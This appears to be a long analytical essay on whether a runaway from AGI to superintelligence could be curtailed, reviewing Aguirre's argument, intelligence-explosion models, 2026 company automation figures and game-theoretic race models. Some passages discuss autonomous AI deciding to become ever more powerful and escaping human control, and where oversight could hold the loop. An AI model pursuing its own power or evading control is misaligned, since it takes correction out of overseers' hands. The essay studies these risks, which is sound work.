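# Whether the progression from AGI to superintelligence can be curtailed, and how centralisation, racing and proliferation bear on it

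## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work and can carry out long tasks without a person steering each step. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly every cognitive task. It remains hypothetical and has no agreed technical threshold, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short, because AI that can do AI research would produce better AI, which would do better research. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether anyone could interrupt that process, and about how much the answer depends on who holds AGI and how hard they compete.

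In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physics professor, argues against building AGI at all. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the long essay in March 2025. But in the seventh chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre writes, "The progression of AGI to superintelligence is not a law of nature." He thinks people could still curtail that progression, especially if AGI is fairly centralised and its controllers feel no pressure to race each other. If AGI is both "widely proliferated and highly autonomous", he thinks it would be nearly impossible to keep it from deciding to become more and more powerful.

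The passage is two sentences long and holds four separate claims:

1. Default: unless someone prevents it, AGI leads to a runaway toward superintelligence.
2. Centralisation: the fewer the parties that control AGI, the easier a runaway is to curtail.
3. Racing: the more pressure those parties feel to outrun each other, the harder it is to curtail.
4. Proliferation: once highly autonomous AGI is in many hands, curtailing the runaway is nearly impossible.

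One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and they need different kinds of support. The centralisation and racing claims are comparative, so supporting them means comparing worlds with few and many actors, or with relaxed and frightened ones. The proliferation claim is close to a claim of impossibility, which is much harder to establish. It also covers only AGI that is both widespread and highly autonomous. Aguirre does not say whether the progression could be curtailed if many people held AGI that does little on its own initiative, or if three laboratories held AGI that does a great deal. The first sentence of the passage is about whether people curtail the progression, but in the second the AI itself decides, so the proliferation claim rests on a view about what AI systems would want as well as on how many actors hold them.

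### How high the bar stands

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that combines all three and performs essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts. No single person meets that standard, and he likens such a system to a large collection of top experts combined. He places "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy, below full AGI, and superintelligence above it. At a minimum, he pictures superintelligence as a crowd of AGIs that are each much more capable than the best human expert, think at a hundred times human speed and coordinate superbly.

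This is a higher bar for AGI than the ordinary definition sets, and it makes the default claim look more plausible. If AGI already matches a large body of top experts, it is close to superintelligence, and a fast transition is easier to believe in than if AGI is only a competent professional who works unsupervised, which would leave more progress to make and more time for someone to intervene. The chapter is somewhat vague about where the progression starts. Just before the passage, Aguirre grants that even autonomous AI at expert level might be manageable, much as clever people are, but then says that we will not get to stay at roughly human level. So the runaway he has in mind seems to start before AI meets his own definition of full AGI.

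A runaway is progress from AGI to superintelligence that feeds on itself faster than people can check or stop it. Neither feedback nor speed is enough on its own. Computers have long helped engineers design better computer chips, and people never lost the power to stop that process. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, whether or not anyone could halt it. If a government could switch off the data centres but chose to let such an explosion continue, it would not be a runaway.

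Recursive self-improvement, the process supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence, means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers use the term more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* applies it only to a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Aguirre treats that case as the fastest of several feedback loops. In the slowest, which takes years, success in AI attracts money for better hardware. In faster loops, AI systems generate training data over months and build their own software tools over days or weeks. In early 2025 he judged that these slower loops were active or starting, and that full self-improvement was not yet possible. He also writes in the same essay that the runaway has "arguably" begun, which is true only if the slower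 loops count.

### From Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once a machine is good enough, he wrote, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965) supplied the name "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, added an argument from speed in 1985, and in 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it with numbers. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first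 doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast the question as an open problem about the returns on reinvesting cognitive ability. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership and argued at length that a superintelligent system would be hard to control. Aguirre cites it as the comprehensive statement of the problem. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, counts a "nontrivial minority" of contemporary AI researchers among its supporters.

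Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky expected the singularity, as the explosion came to be known, by 2021. Both predictions were wrong, but the argument for an explosion does not depend on the dates. The philosopher David Chalmers sets it out carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), starting from a first machine more intelligent than its human makers. If each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeded its own maker, then by induction the sequence reaches superintelligence. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. The thesis could fail if returns diminish. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total improvement would be only about 21%, and there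 would be no explosion.

Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that keep intelligent systems from using their capacities, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Curtailing a runaway means deliberately creating a defeater, which fits Aguirre's remark about laws of nature. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to a singularity, more likely than any limit on intelligence, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

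Chalmers also touched on both of Aguirre's conditions. When he put the question to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI beyond human level, since a foreign power might then build it first. This is Aguirre's claim about racing, made fifteen years earlier. Chalmers's view of how the number of machines matters fits Aguirre's argument less well. He allows that superintelligence may well be inevitable if the first machine beyond human level happens to place great value on creating greater ones. Other machines at that level may hold it in check if they already exist, but a world with a single AGI project would lack that check.

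### What drives the process, and how a race ends

Aguirre names three forces that would push AI beyond human level. The first is competition among developers for profit and power. The second is competition among users who cannot risk falling behind, such as a chief executive whose rivals take advice from AGI, or a commander whose enemy does. The third, which he considers most important, is AGI's ability to improve itself. AGI would by definition be better than people at designing AI, so people would only have to ask it to improve itself, or let it. He adds that human level is not a natural stopping point for cognition, since existing systems already exceed people at many things.

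His conditional claim covers only the competition between developers. Without that competition, users would still demand ever better advice, though a developer with no rivals could at least refuse to provide it. Self-improvement would operate as readily inside a monopoly as in a crowded market, but "ask it to, or let it" still describes a human decision. If centralisation helps, it does so by leaving that decision to few enough people that someone can refuse and be obeyed.

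Aguirre argues that a race, once begun, can end in only four ways. Agreement or outside force can stop it. One party can win by developing strong AGI and then stopping the others. The racers can destroy each other's capacity to race. Or several of them can reach superintelligence at roughly the same time.

He is pessimistic about nearly all of this. Stopping companies would require a national government, stopping countries would require unprecedented coordination, and every proposal for caution meets the reply that a rival will rush ahead. To win, a racer must arrive first and then keep everyone else from arriving later. Other governments, some with nuclear weapons, would foresee this and have strong reasons to steal or wreck the leading project, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip manufacturing. If the race continues, either the AI systems escape control or several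 hostile powers each control one. He concludes that unless the race is stopped, it will end in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner. In a footnote, he suggests that the racers may avoid this by coming to understand that the race is suicidal. He believes this happened late in the Cold War, when the prospect of nuclear winter meant that even an unanswered attack would be disastrous for the attacker.

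The four endings differ in whether they curtail a runaway. A stop does, and so does mutual destruction, though nobody would choose it. A win does only if the winner then declines to go further alone. The list omits a race in which every party keeps trying but progress slows to a halt because returns diminish, as in Chalmers's example. Aguirre thinks that unlikely, but game theory cannot rule it out, because it depends on facts about AI research.

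Aguirre does not, however, advocate centralised AGI. He counts the concentration of power in a few private companies among AGI's main harms, and says that no existing institution could house its development without inviting immediate attack. A multilateral laboratory, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics centre, might be able to, but he does not expect one soon. He describes the present as a handful of massive companies racing each other, which roughly meets his condition on the number of developers but not his condition on competitive pressure.

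### Three ways to curtail, four ways to be centralised

Curtailing the progression to superintelligence can mean stopping, capping or slowing it. A stop can be temporary or permanent. A cap lets development continue up to a set level. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Slowing makes development take longer without setting an endpoint, so that people can keep deciding whether to continue. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown of this kind across the leading laboratories.

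Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Even if everyone complies with a cap on computation, capability can still rise, because better algorithms and data reduce the computation that a given ability requires. A two-year delay might give people time to arrange a stop, but it is not itself a stop. A company that halts its own training may not slow the field much if its rivals are close behind.

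"Centralised" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean that few projects build the most capable systems, or that those projects are in few countries. It can also mean that few parties hold the weights, the billions or trillions of trained numbers that make up a model and that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Or it can mean that few parties own the compute, which includes the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models.

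These do not always go together in practice. Meta, a single company in one country, built Llama 3.1 405B and then published the weights, so one project produced a model that any number of people could hold. Aguirre notes that a version without safeguards had leaked before that, and that further training can strip the safeguards from any published model of the current type. A CERN for AI would be one project answering to many countries. A dozen competing developers might all rent their machines from the same three companies.

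Each meaning also affects a different part of the argument. The number of projects and countries determines how many parties must agree to a halt, and the number of compute owners determines how many sites an inspector must watch. The number of weight holders matters most for the proliferation claim, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, whatever it later agrees to. Aguirre does not say which meaning he intends by "relatively centralized". The contrast with "widely proliferated" suggests weight holders, while his mention of parties under pressure to race suggests projects or countries. Data on the concentration of chip ownership would therefore leave much of his claim untested.

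### What anyone could have observed

No one has seen a runaway, or seen anyone curtail one. AI already speeds up AI research at one leading developer, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the evaluators did not find it capable of major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. If no runaway ever happens, it would be hard to tell whether restraint prevented it or diminishing returns meant there was never anything to curtail, since either could explain the outcome.

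The available evidence is therefore indirect. Growth models and formal models of races show what follows from their assumptions. Tests, recorded incidents and industry data describe current AI systems and the current market. Evidence about what people might do when they face the decision comes from simulation games, expert surveys, the conduct of companies and governments in 2026, the history of other dangerous technologies and the drafted plans for a halt.

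## Models and measurements of AI improving AI

Economists who study innovation have equations for how fast an industry finds new ideas, and over the past decade some of them have applied these to AI that does AI research. In this work, Chalmers's question about proportionality becomes a question about one number, r, which measures how quickly the returns to research diminish. The equations also list the inputs to research: human labour, data, chips for experiments and chips to run the AI researchers. These inputs matter for curtailing a runaway because somebody can withhold one that the process needs.

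### The doubling-time formula

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much researchers get out of a given quantity of chips. A doubles when a new method lets the same chips run twice as many equally able AI systems. Suppose that A is proportional to the total research done so far, raised to the power r. Doubling A then requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

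A fixed group of human researchers would find each doubling slower than the last, whatever the value of r. If AI systems do the research, however, doubling A also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1 this ratio is below 1 and progress speeds up. When r is below 1 progress slows down, even though the workforce keeps growing. The table works the formula through for a first doubling of 6 months, which is not far from the present pace, since software efficiency that triples every year doubles in about seven and a half months.

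| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 21 months | 21 months |

If r is infinitely large, ideas never get harder to find, and the formula gives Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

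Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the threshold with an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI worker writes three research papers in three months, and the results let the same hardware run two workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish it in two months, so progress accelerates even though research has become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the previous one.

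At r = 1.2 the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 55 months, which no computer could do. It gives this result because it assumes that r stays at 1.2 however many doublings have already happened, and that no other input runs short as the workforce doubles. Real algorithms can be improved only so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that is 50% efficient can be improved by at most a factor of two. As easy gains run out, r falls, and once it is below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. The 55-month figure therefore shows only that the formula must stop applying before then.

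Whether the series converges makes little difference, though, to whether AGI would progress to superintelligence. If r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings and then collapsed, software would still have improved about a thousandfold in a little over three years. Davidson similarly argues that a process that eventually fizzles out could still pass through a period of tenfold speed.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. If both triple every year, r is 1. Davidson's talk cites work by the research group Epoch AI on programs that classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test set. Doubling the programs' efficiency a second time took slightly less than twice the effort of the first doubling, which puts r just above 1. Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply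 to the algorithms behind AGI.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Davidson used historical estimates of this sort to argue that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion driven by software alone. Their argument depends on AI doing the research, so that better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at finding further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report among studies in which better algorithms alone did not make further algorithms easy enough to find for growth to accelerate.

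Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on both research inputs and outputs very imperfect. An error of a few tenths in r is enough to move from the second-to-last row of the table to the top row. The historical record therefore makes an intelligence explosion hard to rule out, but does not show that one is likely.

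In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate such an explosion. They assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and more compute the other half, then hold compute constant and let cognitive labour rise in proportion to the level of software. In a summary of the paper, Davidson gives their guess as about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be alarming but would leave governments months to act, while ten would leave them very little time.

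### Would compute hold it back?

AI companies were adding chips as well as researchers during the years these estimates are based on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without that growth. Sceptics doubt that it could, because researchers must test ideas on real hardware, and adding more AI researchers does not make an experiment finish sooner.

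Economists express this dispute through the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and cognitive labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra research effort yields less and less unless compute also grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the two are substitutes, software improvement alone can produce an intelligence explosion as long as research output outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the condition that r exceeds 1. If they are complements, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and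 Wu find fairly implausible.

They tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from how four companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people toward chips should show how substitutable the two are. The simple version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other version assumes that a useful experiment has to run near the scale of the best models, which has grown over time, and it gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

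The simple version uses somewhat better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely. However, there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the measure of research compute is a guess. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, though the two estimates may define research and training differently. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the frontier version could be badly wrong. Both later joined Cunningham's paper, which calls their result inconclusive.

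Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a fast takeoff, though not a decisive one. He replies that current experiments waste a lot of compute. Some have subtle bugs that careful thought would have caught, and others keep running after the answer is clear because nobody is watching. With abundant AI labour, every run could have a full-time supervisor and a long analysis afterwards. Many improvements, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often with less than 1% of the original computation), also need little experimental compute. He gives a similar answer to the objection that retraining takes months. If software has improved 10,000-fold, a laboratory can cut training from three months to one, lose a factor of three, and still be more than 3,000 times ahead.

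These are plausible ways to save compute, but each has a limit. Once researchers have removed every bug and wasted hour, they need more chips or a new idea to make further progress. Davidson acknowledges that no one has observed a field receive a vast amount of thinking while its other inputs stayed fixed.

The sceptics have a separate argument, based on how algorithms perform at different scales. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has run at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If many improvements pay off only at large scale, better algorithms cannot replace bigger training runs. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, capability rises with A until A reaches T, after which better algorithms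 don't help. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit the compute they have.

### A threshold for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues' main contribution is a test that someone could apply to present AI systems. They ask when an acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. That happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

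r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results from many benchmarks on a common scale. Across past models, the index has risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

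Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same span. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way.

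That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives an r of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, which is below their estimate for the present. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration shows which numbers matter, but little is publicly known about them.

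It also describes research that people still largely run. The doubling-time formula applies when AI does all the research and effort rises one for one with A. In 2026 an improvement in AI raises research effort by much less, because people and experiments account for so much of it. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI improvements to have a growing effect on research effort, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

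On their index, using the 6.5-point slope, each doubling of software adds about 4.5 points. Ten doublings would add about 45, nearly three times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how many points separate AGI from superintelligence, or whether the index would still be meaningful at that level.

An acceleration could also be lopsided. AI may become excellent at work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, without gaining the judgement that other work needs. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to zero. Total efficiency doubles, but further gains depend on progress in the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than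 a general one. It would be remarkable, but it would fall short of superintelligence unless the narrow system discovered methods that carried over to everything else, which they also consider possible.

### The 22-author paper and the companies' figures

Chan and colleagues were more worried in a paper published thirteen days after Cunningham's. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft who signed in a personal capacity. They estimate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on frontier AI. They write that preliminary evidence suggests the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could still slow or prevent an intelligence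 explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek press report on the paper.

*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press report by 董静 (Dong Jing), says the paper uses historical data from three fields of AI research, which give central estimates of r of about 1.2 to 1.9. According to the report, if AI research becomes fully automated and returns of that size persist, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take five weeks. In the simple formula, with a first doubling of 6 months, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 19 months at r = 1.9 but only after about four years at r = 1.2. To get there in a year and a half at r = 1.2, the first doubling would have to take just over two months. A tenfold rise in a year and a half therefore depends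 on r holding up, and on either a high r or a large jump in speed at the moment of automation.

The paper's evidence that automation is close comes mainly from the companies. By Anthropic's index, its own systems completed 1% or less of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in February and March 2026, and 26% in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also tested its models against human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

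The companies chose what to count in all of these series, did the counting themselves and decided what to publish, and they have commercial reasons to look advanced. Staff can also misjudge their own speed. A study of early-2025 tools found that AI lowered engineers' productivity. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, an evaluation group, put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Results also conflict within the same company's tests, where AI systems generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging.

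The share of work that is automated also doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose that Anthropic's 26% measures working time, and that the AI's part now takes no time. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.35 times as fast. People also work faster with AI on the parts they still do, which raises the figure, but this limit could explain why Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress even though the index climbed so steeply. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam raises the same doubt about OpenAI, whose results on real research tasks he reads as flat.

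CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, convened experts in July 2025. Some saw the use of AI in research as a step toward full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The 2026 figures make the second view harder to hold about the laboratories' daily work. They are much weaker evidence about acceleration, because a steep rise in the share of automated tasks could be the start of either an explosion or a long plateau.

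### Where someone could hold the loop

Compute is the most tangible input, but a controller may have to do more than stop buying chips. Forethought's simulation and Whitfill and Wu's model both hold compute fixed, so any explosion in them happens without new hardware. If compute and labour are complements, or if new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a freeze on new hardware would be enough to slow the process. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the controller would have to take away chips that are already running, either those used for experiments or those that run the AI researchers. Switching off all of these chips would work whatever the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ). A freeze would still break the slower feedback loop that runs through money and hardware. Outsiders can already obstruct that loop, as local opposition did when at least 20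 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

A developer can also refuse to let a new model do research. In the doubling-time formula, progress becomes explosive because better models enlarge the research workforce, which they can do only if they are put to work on research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, and note that regulation can maintain a gap between them. If the research workforce stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so progress slows even at values of r that would otherwise produce an explosion. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes nearly 11 and the third takes 19.

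However, the refusal has to cover more than new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that yield more AI research from the same compute from improvements that let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. A laboratory that kept its old model but learned to run it with a tenth of the compute could run ten times as many AI researchers. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a laboratory was keeping such a promise, because this work happens inside the company. Chan and colleagues therefore want auditors inside the laboratories, and mandatory reports on how much research AI does and how companies use it in high-stakes research decisions.

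Requiring human approval slows AI progress by keeping a necessary step at human speed. Davidson hoped that people would insist on approving decisions about safety, ethics and law, and observed that this could hold back progress even if AI thought a hundred times as fast as people. If approvals take up a tenth of a project's time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project goes at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability* treats research tasks as complements and has the share that only people can do shrink as technology improves, so reserving certain decisions for people would keep that share from shrinking below a minimum. How much approval slows progress depends on how seriously people review the decisions, and the pressure to skip that review grows as the rest of the work speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a month's wait for approval would delay work that would take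 ten months today, giving a developer with a close rival a strong incentive to sign without reading.

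## Formal models of racing and of agreements to stop

A developer that signs approvals without reading them because a rival is close behind is trading safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a small mathematical game, which later researchers adapted to races between states. Other models deal with agreements to stop, where the difficulty is trust, because a party willing to stop if the others do has to find out whether they have.

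### A race among teams

In the game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability (its skill at building AI) drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

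A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a tenth of the range of skill, which will rarely change the winner. If μ is 0.1, almost any difference in precautions decides the race.

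Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose two teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it s × e. Against that, it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(2e). With n teams each wins one time in n, the cost falls to ε/n, and the equilibrium is

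s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race takes less care because it will probably lose, in which case its precautions make no difference.

The other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more care. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses Δ/e, also capped at 1, which is just risky enough that the second team gains nothing by trying to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

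| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, and having fewer teams usually lowers it too. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that groups merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. The exception to having fewer teams is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. More teams can then be safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

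The model gives only limited support to Aguirre's claims about centralisation and racing. Every team in it must build AI and chooses only how carefully to do so, so the model covers accidents on the way to a powerful system but does not cover whether any team would stop. A lone team would choose complete safety because it has no race to lose, and the risk would be zero. This result assumes that complete precautions always work and that a team skimps on them only to beat a rival, never to satisfy its customers.

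### What rivals know, and how much a small lead is worth

In the table, the risk rises as the teams learn more. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger comes from a close race between the top two, and the probability of such a race falls in proportion to 1/μ as skill becomes more important. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that falls much faster, in proportion to 1/μⁿ. The ranking can reverse if skill and enmity both matter little. For two teams with μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are known and 78% when each team knows only its own.

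In this game the highest score always wins, so a hair's breadth of extra recklessness can decide everything. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

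The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever anyone does. A side with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model converges to the 2013 model.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting a corner raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, which leaves the laggard little reason to gamble, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to abandon precautions. In the worked example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition only when the decisiveness parameter, m, is above about 6, and it is the safer one below that.

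Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low while researchers are still searching for a method that works and high when a technology extends an existing one. It would be high in a runaway, since a developer whose AI improves itself could turn a lead of weeks into one that nobody can close. In that case, publishing how far AI research has been automated, as Chan and colleagues want developers to do, could make a close race worse if nothing else restrained the racers.

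Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with nuclear and missile history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in America, Germany and the Soviet Union still published results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer and funding had increased sharply, and the Americans later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could by itself explain the hurry.

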